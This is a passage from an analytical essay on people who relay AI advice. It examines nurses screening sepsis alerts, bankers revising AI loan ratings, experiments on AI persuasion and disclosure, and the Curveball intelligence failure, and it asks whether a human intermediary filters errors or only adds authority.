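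The nurses were also in a weaker position than the analyst in the port example, who knows more about the port than the minister. They monitored patients remotely, while the physician they phoned could examine the patient. One nurse said she didn't argue with physicians who weren't worried about sepsis, because they knew the patient and she was looking at a screen. Her main advantage was having time to read the record.

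A bedside nurse may know things that neither the model nor the physician does. *Detecting sepsis* found that nurses suspected infection earlier than physicians did in patients who later moved to intensive care, possibly because nurses spend more time with patients and notice subtle changes. The finding concerns nurses' own judgement and does not show how well they screen a model's warnings. Still, it suggests that a hospital choosing someone to filter those warnings should consider the bedside nurse before a nurse watching a tablet elsewhere.

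### Getting physicians to listen

A large part of the nurses' work was persuading physicians to take the warnings seriously. Elish, who wrote about moral crumple zones, studied Sepsis Watch with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. Data & Society, the research institute that published their report, says the nurses managed professional hierarchies and did "emotional labor" to communicate risk scores to doctors. Data & Society's *Disruption and repair* describes how they also used what they knew of the team's schedules.

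Sandhu and colleagues found in interviews that nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided phoning just before shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They tried to be brief, direct and polite. Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner who worked on the project, said they gathered information to "arm ourselves for that phone call".

Good timing and manners have nothing to do with whether a patient has sepsis, so they should make physicians more receptive to wrong warnings as well as right ones. In this sense the nurses added to the model's authority. Physicians said a call got their attention immediately, whereas they were likely to ignore a pop-up. They also complained that calls disrupted their work, especially when the nurse had nothing new to tell them.

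This wasn't laundering, because the physicians knew that the calls came from Sepsis Watch, and the nurses were open about relaying a computer's assessment. But the warnings influenced even physicians who didn't believe them. Some said they watched the patient more closely afterwards or ordered tests sooner. Early on, nurses also heard physicians worry about being sued if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. That worry gives physicians a reason to act on a doubtful warning, and it is harder to deny having received a phone call than a pop-up.

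After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call when a physician had already clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treating it. This reduced the number of calls without asking nurses to judge the model's warnings, since they only had to check the record for the physician's decision. But a rule like this can't stop false alarms about patients no doctor has assessed yet, and those are the most likely to mislead.

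### Passing on 55 per cent of alerts

Nurses at two emergency departments run by the University of California San Diego have more discretion. A deep learning model called COMPOSER estimates the risk of sepsis, and when a nurse opens the chart of a patient at risk, an alert appears with the main factors behind the estimate. She can answer that she suspects no infection, that tests or treatment are already under way, or that she will notify a physician immediately.

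*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers the model's first five months, from December 2022 to April 2023. Nurses chose to notify a physician for about 55 per cent of alerts and closed about 6 per cent without answering. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month on average, so fatigue probably doesn't explain why they held alerts back.

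To judge whether the nurses were filtering out false alarms, we need to know which alerts they held back. In earlier work, about 20 per cent of COMPOSER's alerts were right at the setting these hospitals used. If that was still true, 100 alerts would include 20 right ones and 80 false alarms, and the 55 that nurses passed on could have included all 20 right ones or none of them.

| How nurses choose 55 of 100 alerts | Right alerts passed on (of 20) | False alarms passed on (of 80) | Share of passed alerts that are right |
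|---|---|---|---|
| Without telling right from wrong | 11 | 44 | 20% |
| With some skill | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| As well as possible | 20 | 35 | 36% |

Even in the best case, the nurses would pass on 44 per cent of the false alarms. By the break-even condition, they would then reduce the harm from false alarms only if physicians were less than 2.3 times as likely to act on a false alarm from a nurse as on one they received directly. If the nurses couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, the limit would be 1.8 times. The study didn't measure this ratio, but it may well be above 1, given how differently Duke's physicians treated calls and pop-ups.

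A nurse who holds back an alert may still agree with the model. If she answers that treatment is under way, for example, she may see no need to tell the physician again. Counting her answer as a rejected false alarm would make the nurses look more sceptical than they were, and counting it as a missed case of sepsis would make them look careless.

COMPOSER also does some filtering itself, marking a patient as "indeterminate" and raising no alert if the patient's data are too unlike the cases it learned from. Boussina and colleagues say this reduced false alarms by 75 per cent in earlier tests. If the filter removes the model's more obvious mistakes, the ones that reach the nurse may be harder to spot, so a nurse could stop fewer errors without being any less careful.

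The study contains one sign that nurses held back some correct warnings. The study compared how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics, depending on the nurse's answer. In its example of an 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse said she would notify a physician and 14.5 hours if she said she suspected no infection. Everyone in this comparison had sepsis by the study's definition, so a nurse who said she suspected no infection was probably rejecting a correct warning.

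The nurse's answer may not have caused the delay. Patients with less obvious signs would probably have got antibiotics later even if a physician had seen every alert. After adjusting for age and illness, patients whose nurse said treatment was already under way got antibiotics less than an hour later than those whose nurse notified a physician, so the nurses' answers may partly reflect how far treatment had already progressed. The researchers don't report how many patients with sepsis fell into each group, so it's unclear how often nurses rejected correct warnings.

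### Whether the nurses saved lives

After the two departments introduced COMPOSER, 9.5 per cent of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4 per cent that a statistical model predicted without it. Staff completed the recommended set of treatments for 53.4 per cent of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4 per cent.

This was a before-and-after study, with no comparison emergency department that went without COMPOSER during the same months. The death rate was 10.3 per cent before COMPOSER was introduced, so more than half of the estimated improvement of 1.9 percentage points depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at one of the hospitals but not at the other.

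The alerts may also have been too few to explain the whole improvement. The researchers estimate that 22 more patients survived. At 235 alerts a month, about 1,100 appeared during the study, and if 20 per cent were right, roughly 225 were for patients with sepsis. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of those patients would have died, so the alerts would have had to save about 22 of those 26.

That estimate is rough, and the mismatch has several possible explanations. The alerts may have been right more often than in earlier work, in which case the table above understates how well the nurses filtered them. If half of the alerts were right, nurses who passed on 55 per cent of all alerts could in principle have stopped 90 per cent of the false alarms. The patients who triggered alerts may also have been much more likely to die than other patients with sepsis.

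Or the system may have made staff more watchful in general, a possibility Boussina and colleagues mention. A physician at Duke described something similar, imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses looking down from upstairs and waiting for their call. If such a system works this way, it influences decisions even about patients for whom no nurse passes on a warning, so counting alerts would understate the AI's influence.

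Boussina and colleagues' results can't show how much the nurses contributed. Alerts didn't go directly to physicians for any group of patients, so we don't know whether a direct channel would have saved more lives or fewer. The researchers also didn't study patients who turned out not to have sepsis, who are the ones harmed by false alarms and would benefit if nurses stopped them.

### Remote screening followed by a bedside check

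Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, has an AI system called the Advance Alert Monitor that looks for hospital patients who are getting worse. Remote nurses screen its alerts before contacting hospital staff. Slashdot's *Nurses Say Hospital Adoption of Half-Cooked 'AI' Is Reckless* reports the company's claim that the system, which analyses patients' data every hour, could save more than 500 lives a year. That figure covers the whole arrangement, so we can't use it to measure what the screening adds.

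Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser hospital in California, told Scientific American (*AI enters the exam room*) that roughly half of the alerts from a centralised monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

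Mitchell's figure is one nurse's estimate, but even an exact count wouldn't show whether the remote team filters well. Suppose half of the alerts that the team passes to the bedside nurses are right. If 20 per cent of the raw alerts were right, as at San Diego, the team would be filtering well, because it would be four times as likely to pass on a right alert as a wrong one. If half of the raw alerts were already right, the team would be passing on right and wrong alerts at the same rate.

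Each additional check also takes staff time, even when it leads to the correct decision. At another Californian hospital system, UC Davis Health, nurses on a cancer ward spent about a year testing a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. Melissa Beebe, one of the nurses, called the alerts vague and said nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster. The hospital stopped using the sensor, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. A nurse can only reject a vague alert by examining the patient, so most of the work moves from the physician to the nurse.

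### When a sepsis flag became an order for fluids

In a Nevada case, the relay made the AI's advice more forceful. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids.

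Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys weren't working properly. He warned that a large amount of fluid could overwhelm her body and end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. According to Scientific American, a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

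An earlier account, Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care human nurses are pushing back*, differs on the treatment, saying that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. It also says the charge nurse told Hart to follow the hospital's standard protocol, which called for a large dose of fluids straight after a sepsis flag. The hospital told Scientific American that it couldn't comment on a specific case, but that it uses AI to support its staff's judgement, not override it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) describes the event cautiously and notes that the reports give no exact date.

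The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events. The system flagged a risk of sepsis, the protocol called for a treatment in response, and the charge nurse turned that into an instruction. The added authority came from the protocol and the charge nurse's rank. Neither had anything to do with this patient, for whom the usual treatment was dangerous.

Neither account says whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was right, and the charge nurse's decision would count as a success in a study of how often nurses pass on right and wrong alerts. The mistake was responding to a possible diagnosis with a treatment that didn't suit her. Research on relays therefore also has to record what the relays tell people to do about a warning.

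The person who caught the mistake was further along the chain than the relay and had less authority. Hart had examined the patient, but the treatment changed only because a physician happened to overhear. In the port example, the equivalent would be a junior consular officer who knows that the navy is holding its spring exercise but has no way to reach the minister. A hospital could rely less on luck by letting any nurse who objects to an order given after an AI alert call a physician directly.

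This one reported near miss shows only that automation bias can affect a relay who has been told about relevant evidence close at hand. It can't show how often charge nurses turn alerts into orders, partly because people have more reason to tell a journalist about a dangerous argument than about the many times a nurse ignores a false alarm.

### How to find out whether nurses filter

Duke's nurses chose when and how to deliver warnings, and San Diego's nurses kept nearly half of them from physicians. Neither study shows that the nurses stopped a larger share of wrong warnings than of right ones. The San Diego nurses probably did to some extent, because they were caring for the patients and could see the reasons for the model's warnings. But how much is unknown, and some of the warnings they withheld were ones that physicians no longer needed.

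A hospital like the one in San Diego, which already records nurses' answers, could measure this fairly easily. Researchers would need to find out what happened to every patient who triggered an alert, whether or not the nurse passed it on, and then compare how often nurses passed on alerts for patients who had sepsis and for those who didn't. They would also need to separate out alerts about patients already receiving treatment.

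Deciding which alerts were right is harder. Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if signs of organ failure came with a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. Physicians order both, and they are more likely to do so after a nurse tells them about an alert. An alert can therefore be more likely to count as correct if the nurse passes it on than if she holds it back, so a nurse who chose alerts at random could appear to have some skill.

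Specialists who didn't know the nurse's answer could review a sample of cases, but Sendak and colleagues note that experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis. Hospitals could also test the nurses before a system goes live. Both Duke and San Diego first ran their models silently, without sending alerts to the staff treating the patients. During such a period, nurses could mark which alerts they would pass on without physicians hearing about them, so their choices couldn't affect treatment or who was later diagnosed.

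A silent test can measure how often advice would be passed on, but not whether physicians would follow it, because they receive nothing. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians follow the recommended process. Compliance measures influence, not benefit, since a physician who completes every recommended step for a patient without sepsis has also complied.

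Randomly choosing who receives an alert would separate the nurse's contribution from the model's. According to Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, trial NCT06117618 uses this design. It assigns hospital inpatients to four groups, in which alerts go to nobody, the nurse, the prescribing clinician, or both. Syfrah also lists a matching trial in the emergency department.

Comparing the nurse-only group with the clinician-only group would test a relay against a direct channel, which neither the Duke nor the San Diego study did. The group in which both receive the alert could show whether a nurse still makes a difference when the clinician has already seen it. However, the alerts in these trials use a fixed checklist of signs of inflammation, so the results would apply to AI only by analogy. Clinicians can also see why a checklist raised an alert, whereas Duke's physicians couldn't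 see why Sepsis Watch raised one.

Both trials mainly test whether alerts lead to faster treatment. Judged on speed alone, a nurse who forwarded every alert at once would do better than one who took ten minutes to rule out a false alarm. To measure the benefit of the second nurse's check, the researchers would also have to count how many patients without sepsis received antibiotics in each group.

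## Does the same advice carry more weight when a human delivers it?

Physicians at Duke answered a nurse's phone call but tended to ignore pop-ups. The hospital never sent the same warning both ways, so we can't tell how much the nurse added. A large German savings bank provided direct evidence about relays in 2021 by making something close to that comparison. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI rated personal loans, bankers revised its ratings, and customers saw either the AI's ratings or the revised ones before deciding whether to invest.

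### Bankers revise an AI's loan ratings

The loans came from a website where people lend money to strangers. All of them had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted. They trained a neural network on about a million other loans to estimate the chance of default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. The network recommended investing whenever the expected return was higher than that of keeping the money. It correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73 per cent of loans that weren't in its training data.

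In the first stage, 27 bankers each rated the risk of ten loans on a seven-step scale and recommended whether to invest in each one. They were paid for correct recommendations. They then saw the AI's risk rating, but not its recommendation, and answered again. Seeing the rating raised the share of their recommendations that matched the AI's from about 59 per cent to 70 per cent.

Those disagreements didn't make the advice better. The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

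For the second stage, the researchers picked ten loans and used the bankers' most common final answer on each. That answer differed from the AI's recommendation on two loans. The bankers recommended one good loan that the AI had rejected, and rejected another good loan that the AI had recommended. Customers saw either the AI's recommendations or the bankers', and both sets were right on seven of the ten loans.

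### What the customers did

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches, of whom 130 gave usable answers. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of the ten loans, then received advice and decided again. A lottery picked some customers whose decisions would pay out real money. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and a second that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second, but the researchers described it as the manager's without mentioning the AI.

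On four of the loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical ratings and recommendations, so the only difference in what customers saw was how the adviser was described. Customers' final decisions on these loans matched the advice 79.2 per cent of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3 per cent when the AI advised alone. In a regression covering all ten loans, which adjusts for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions, the estimated effect of involving a banker was 15.5 percentage points.

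The effect was 21.3 points for the loans with higher risk ratings and 9.4 points for the others, where it wasn't statistically significant. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a banker matters most when customers are unsure. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the banker may have mattered equally for both kinds of loan.

Hiding the AI's part made no significant difference. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice 5.4 points more often than those who also knew about the AI, but with about 40 people in each group, a gap that size could be due to chance. The banker's involvement therefore added weight even when customers knew that an AI had contributed. Those customers had read that the manager always made the final recommendation, "never the artificial intelligence", so they may have thought of the advice as the manager's.

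This looks like laundering, because customers gave the advice extra weight after bankers revised it, whether or not they knew about the AI, even though the revisions didn't make it more accurate. But nobody deceived the customers who knew about the AI. They knew that the banker had the final say, and had no way of knowing that the banker's revisions hadn't helped.

### How much wrong advice a banker would have to stop

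With the bank's figures, the break-even condition (p × r < d) holds only if p, the share of wrong recommendations that a banker passes on, is below 68.3/79.2, or about 0.86. A banker would therefore have to stop more than about 14 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

That calculation assumes that nobody would make the mistake without the advice. But customers in the experiment made the recommended choice on those four loans 67 per cent of the time before seeing any advice. In the AI group, 124 of 180 decisions matched the recommendation before the advice and 123 matched it afterwards. In the group with the banker, the number rose from 110 to 133 out of 168. The AI alone therefore had almost no net effect on these decisions, while the same recommendations noticeably influenced customers when a banker backed them.

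To allow for this, let b be the probability that someone makes the same wrong choice without advice. The condition then becomes:

p × r + (1 − p) × b < d

If b is 0.67, the banker can pass on only about 9 per cent of the wrong recommendations. This result is very fragile because it depends on a gap of about one percentage point between d and b, which is too small to measure with 348 decisions. The share the banker really has to stop could be anywhere from modest to almost total.

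A more basic problem is that the advice on all four of these loans was right, so the comparison shows how much weight a banker adds to good recommendations, while the break-even condition is about bad ones. If a banker adds the same weight to both, the average customer would follow 5.5 of the seven right recommendations and 2.4 of the three wrong ones, compared with 4.8 and 2.0 with the AI alone. Customers might do better or worse, depending on how costly the mistakes were.

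Yang and colleagues report that customers who got the banker's version had payoffs about 45 per cent higher than those who got the AI's. They measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, which gives far more weight to losing the whole €100 than to missing a large gain, so this doesn't mean customers made 45 per cent more money. Across all three groups, the average payoff per decision was €115 before the advice and €111 after it. One mistake the AI and the bankers shared was advising against the most profitable loan on the list, which would have turned €100 into €231.

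### Comfort, or belief in better advice

Yang and colleagues argue that customers followed the banker because a human presence was reassuring, not because they expected better advice. If customers had expected the banker and the AI to catch each other's mistakes, they should have followed the pair more than the banker alone, but they didn't.

The researchers tested this explanation online in 2024 with 100 German speakers and included 87 of them in the analysis. The participants saw the same ten loans, but this time everyone received the bankers' version of the advice and read that the adviser was right about 70 per cent of the time. Half were told that the advice came from an AI, and half that it came from a bank adviser with access to one.

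The follow-up also removed an imbalance in the original bank experiment. The descriptions of the banker had included a promise that the manager's commission gave no incentive to mislead customers, while the description of the AI hadn't mentioned incentives. That promise alone might have made people more trusting.

Decisions matched the advice 71 per cent of the time with the banker and 65 per cent with the AI. That difference just missed statistical significance, but a regression that controlled for participants' first decisions and other characteristics found a significant effect of 7.1 percentage points. This is less than half the estimate from the bank, though both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be the same. A relay would have to stop about 8 per cent of wrong advice to break even, based on the raw shares and the simpler formula.

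The follow-up is a better test of added authority than the original. Participants had read that the two advisers were equally accurate, so a banker's involvement gave them no reason to expect better advice, yet they followed the advice more often when a banker was involved. They may not have entirely believed the accuracy figure. When asked beforehand, they had expected a banker with an AI to be right 76 per cent of the time, an AI 69 per cent and a banker alone 65 per cent. However, these expectations didn't predict who followed the advice.

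The evidence that comfort explains the effect is weaker. People who had been unsure of their first decisions said they felt more comfortable and content about relying on the adviser when a banker was involved, and people who felt that way followed the advice more. But taking these feelings into account reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, which leaves most of it unexplained. Participants rated their feelings after deciding, so some may have felt comfortable because they had already followed the advice. Yang and colleagues had also suggested that people might like sharing the responsibility with someone, but found no significant evidence of this.

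Feelings about AI may have changed since then. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT and others with another participant. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human adviser (by 0.92 standard deviations), but they donated about the same amount whether they had talked to the AI, a person or nobody.

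This suggests that feelings about an adviser are a poor guide to what people do with the advice. The study isn't a strong test of whether the source matters, because when they suggested an amount, the AI and human advisers both averaged about £36. Also, over a third of the people talking to a human thought they were talking to an AI, although the donation results were the same among those who didn't.

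Other experiments have found that people give human advice no extra weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses data from 2022 in which people received identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They changed their beliefs by similar amounts under both labels. Liu and Sinchaisri also found no consistent preference for a human expert over an AI. The savings bank's customers, by contrast, got their advice in a branch from a manager at their own bank. A minister's relationship with an analyst is more like that than like an anonymous label on a screen, so the bank result may apply better to a ministry, but nobody has tested this.

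### When human advisers make their own case

In the bank experiment, customers saw a rating and a recommendation, with no argument for either. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested advisers who gave arguments and found that an AI influenced people more than humans did.

Participants in their online experiment chose how much of a fixed income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same made-up index. The first fund charged 2 units for each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, while the second charged 6 units and 3 per cent. A person investing 50 units keeps the equivalent of (50 − 2) × 0.91, or 43.7 units, with the first fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97, or 42.7 units, with the second. At 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. Whatever the market does, the first fund pays more to people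 who invest up to 66 units and the second pays more to everyone else. Each participant therefore had one correct choice, and following advice to pick the other fund was clearly a mistake.

A chatbot or a person argued for a fund chosen at random. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the participant picked that fund. In one version of the chatbot, participants read that their bank provided it and that the bank, played by another participant, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. They didn't know which choice would earn the bank the bonus.

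Without advice, 63.7 per cent of participants chose the better fund. With advice, the shares were:

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no affiliation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

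The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants knew that the bank had an interest in their choice. Paid participants steered people less in both directions than the chatbot did. Professional advisers came closer, but that group had only 200 participants, so the comparison is rough.

Even people who didn't need advice could be misled by it. Among those who had invested enough for the second fund to be better, 88 per cent chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the wrong fund.

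These results seem to contradict the bank experiment, but the human advisers did different jobs. The bankers put their names to recommendations that an AI had helped to produce, and on four loans the customers saw exactly what the AI would have told them. Greubel and colleagues' human advisers had to work out what to say and argue for it without any AI output, so they differed from the chatbot in their words as well as in being human. Greubel and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

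Their analysis of the transcripts suggests that the words mattered most. A language model that didn't know who had written each side rated the chatbot's advice 6.2 out of 9 for persuasiveness and the humans' advice 4.7. People followed the AI 12.2 points more often than the humans, and adjusting for the persuasiveness rating reduced this gap to 2.2 points. The same model had written the chatbot's messages, which could have biased its ratings in their favour, but a model from another company gave similar results. When the researchers also adjusted for features of the language such as tone, a gap of 6.3 points remained.

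A relay who forwards an AI's text under their own name combines the AI's argument with a human's standing. Neither experiment tested that combination. Röttger and colleagues came closer, finding that readers trusted AI-assisted political paragraphs more than human-written ones when they believed a person had written both. If the two advantages add up, forwarded AI advice could be more persuasive than advice from either the AI or a human adviser alone.

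A relay who makes the case in their own words may be less persuasive than the AI. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, 51 per cent of people chose the worse fund when a paid participant recommended it, compared with 65 per cent when the bank's chatbot did. Replacing the chatbot with a person would therefore have reduced the harm even if that person passed on every bad recommendation. In the port example, the briefer who answers the minister's questions from memory resembles the paid participant, while the analyst who pastes the model's two pages into her paper is closer to the untested combination. The ministry might be safer from a manipulative model if staff had to explain its forecasts without quoting them, although they would also make a weaker case for the good ones.

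Style may matter even when the argument stays the same. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote financial advice in several styles, keeping the facts, figures and recommendations identical. One was the neutral, analytical style of an AI, and another was the more structured style of a professional planner. Their 285 American participants preferred the professional style on eight of ten measures, even without a label identifying the author. A relay who rewrites an AI's text in their profession's usual style may therefore give it more authority without changing or checking its content. However, the participants were rating short texts about other people's finances, and better ratings don't always change decisions, as Maier and colleagues' donation results show.

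### Whether disclosure takes the extra weight away

If a human's name gives AI advice too much weight, the bank experiment gives little reason to think that telling the decision maker about the AI would fix this. The customers whose decisions matched the advice 79.2 per cent of the time knew that the banker had worked with an AI.

An earlier experiment also found no effect from disclosing that advice came from an AI. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked people to roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers earning more money. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice averaged 3.98, so some were already lying. Others first read an AI-written text that encouraged them to lie. Their reports averaged 4.59 if they knew only that either a person or an AI had written the text, and 4.61 if they knew that an AI had written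 it.

The researchers used GPT-J, now a very old model, to write the advice. Participants could gain by following it, so they may have wanted an excuse to lie and not cared who supplied it. A minister who already wants to close the consulate might treat a forecast the same way. But the experiment didn't include a person who passed on the AI's text as their own. Participants in the undisclosed group had read that there was a 50 per cent chance an AI had written their advice, so they already had reason to suspect it.

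Kapadia and colleagues tested something closer to the choices a relay faces. They labelled each piece of advice correctly for some participants, left it unlabelled for others, and attached the wrong label for the rest. Correct labels changed ratings very little. But when the AI-style advice carried a financial planner's label instead of none, people rated it 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality and for how well it suited the situation. That comparison was exploratory. If it holds up, an analyst who stays silent about the AI may gain less authority for its advice than one who presents it as her own. In practice, it may be hard to stay silent without also claiming the advice, since a paper with her name on it implies that she wrote it.

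The differences between writing styles were also easiest to see under the AI label. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that people read more critically when they think an AI is the author and defer more when they think an expert is. If so, disclosure would have a benefit that average ratings miss. A minister who knew about the AI might trust the paper about as much overall but be more likely to notice a weak passage. A ministry would also need to know whether disclosure makes readers better at spotting wrong advice, which the researchers didn't test.

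Telling people about a conflict of interest may not work either. Greubel and colleagues' participants knew that the bank could profit from their choice, but they didn't know which choice paid it, so they couldn't tell which way to correct. The researchers also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell them. A footer that reads "AI tools contributed to this paper" has a similar weakness. The minister can't tell from it which claims came from the model or which ones the analyst checked, and so doesn't know which to trust less.

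### What people lose by admitting that they used AI

Disclosing AI use may affect the relay's reputation more than the AI's influence. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less. Even people who often used AI themselves lost trust. It made no difference how people worded the disclosure, or whether it was voluntary or compulsory.

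Schilke and Reimann's finding is compatible with the bank experiment, where disclosing the AI had no significant effect, because they measured trust in a person, while Yang and colleagues measured whether customers followed a recommendation. A customer might think less of a banker who needs an AI and still take the advice. The bank experiment's estimate is also imprecise enough that disclosure could have reduced uptake by as much as 12 or 13 percentage points. The banker's 15.5-point effect comes from customers who knew about the AI, so it already reflects any such loss.

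A later paper by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, looks at why trust falls. It found that people saw work done with AI as less typical of how the job should be done, saw the worker as less committed, and doubted that the result reflected the worker's own judgement. A minister could have good reason for the last two doubts, since the analyst may well have spent less time on an assessment that a model wrote. But an analyst who disclosed using the model and spent the time she saved checking every report would have to convince the minister that she had checked them. She would be in a worse position than a colleague who used the same model without disclosing it and checked nothing.

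That gives staff a reason to hide their use of AI, as Schilke and Reimann point out. They also found that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes them, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*. Whether staying silent is the better choice therefore depends on the risk of being caught. Suppose that an analyst would lose 18 per cent of the minister's trust by admitting to AI use, and 30 per cent by being found out. The analyst would lose less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of discovery was above 60 per cent. That chance is probably much lower if the minister can judge only from the text. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, people who guessed whether a person or an AI had written the advice were right only half of the time.

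Interviews suggest that staff do hide their use of AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) describes workers who removed signs of AI from their writing because they feared being judged, which left their colleagues unsure when anyone had used it. One said that everyone uses AI "but no one is saying it to each other", partly because their employer hadn't finished writing its policy. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) argues that freelancers have particular reason to hide AI use from clients, since their next job depends on public reviews. Analysts' careers similarly depend on what a few senior readers think of their judgement.

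A department could take the choice away from staff by automatically recording when a model contributed to a paper. That would preserve the provenance, but it could also change how staff use the model. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations, and performed worse, when the people evaluating them could see how often they used it. Evaluators were supposed to judge only how accurate a worker was likely to be, but they penalised workers slightly more for adopting three additional AI recommendations than for giving one additional wrong answer.

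If analysts reacted the same way, an automatic record would reduce the AI's influence by discouraging them from using its advice, including good advice. The department might avoid some of this by giving the record to a reviewer who doesn't decide promotions, and by logging what the analyst checked as well as what the model wrote. The minister would then have some reason to trust a carefully checked paper more than an unchecked one, and the analyst would have less to lose by being open about using the model.

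## Do doubts and sources reach the top? Evidence from intelligence briefing

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, its intelligence agencies told the government with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators found none after the invasion. A presidential commission later worked out which officials had doubted the claim and whom they had told. Its findings are evidence about relays by analogy, because the false information came from a man, not an AI.

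### How one man's story became a certainty

An Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad, codenamed Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. The service wouldn't let American officers question him. It sent the results of its interviews to Defense HUMINT, the part of the US Defense Department that gathers intelligence from people. Defense HUMINT passed almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001.

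The Defense HUMINT Service passed on Curveball's reports without trying to check whether he was telling the truth. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, Defense HUMINT officials saw their service as a "conduit" and thought that analysts should judge the reports. The analysts found the reports detailed and technically plausible, but they couldn't tell from the reports alone whether Curveball had seen what he described.

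The agencies' wording on Iraq's biological weapons became firmer although their main source stayed the same. In December 2000, they wrote that reporting from "a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they couldn't confirm this. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002, CIA Director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units. In early October, the agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, that Iraq "has" biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile facilities to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

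Wording can hide a caveat even if no one deletes it. The agencies attributed the estimate's claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people one each. The agencies also called him "credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would take the word to mean that he was reliable.

### Where the doubts stopped

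US officials had several reasons to doubt Curveball before Powell spoke.

| Doubt | Who raised it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| He seemed hung over, and spoke excellent English although the foreign service had said he spoke none | A Defense Department employee who met him in May 2000 | CIA analysts heard about the drinking. CIA operations managers got an email about it the day before Powell's speech |
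| He was "out of control" and his handlers couldn't find him | The foreign service, early 2001 | CIA analysts, but not analysts at other agencies |
| A wall blocked the route he said the mobile units took | Two foreign services, 2001 | Analysts, who set it aside |
| Some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | A second foreign service, April 2002 | CIA analysts |
| He had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator | An official of the service handling him, autumn 2002 | Senior CIA officials, whose accounts conflict |

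Most of these doubts reached the CIA analysts who relied on Curveball, but the analysts explained them away. Some speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive American intelligence. This case doesn't fit the view that relays mainly lose caveats. The analysts' screening failed because they already believed Iraq had the weapons.

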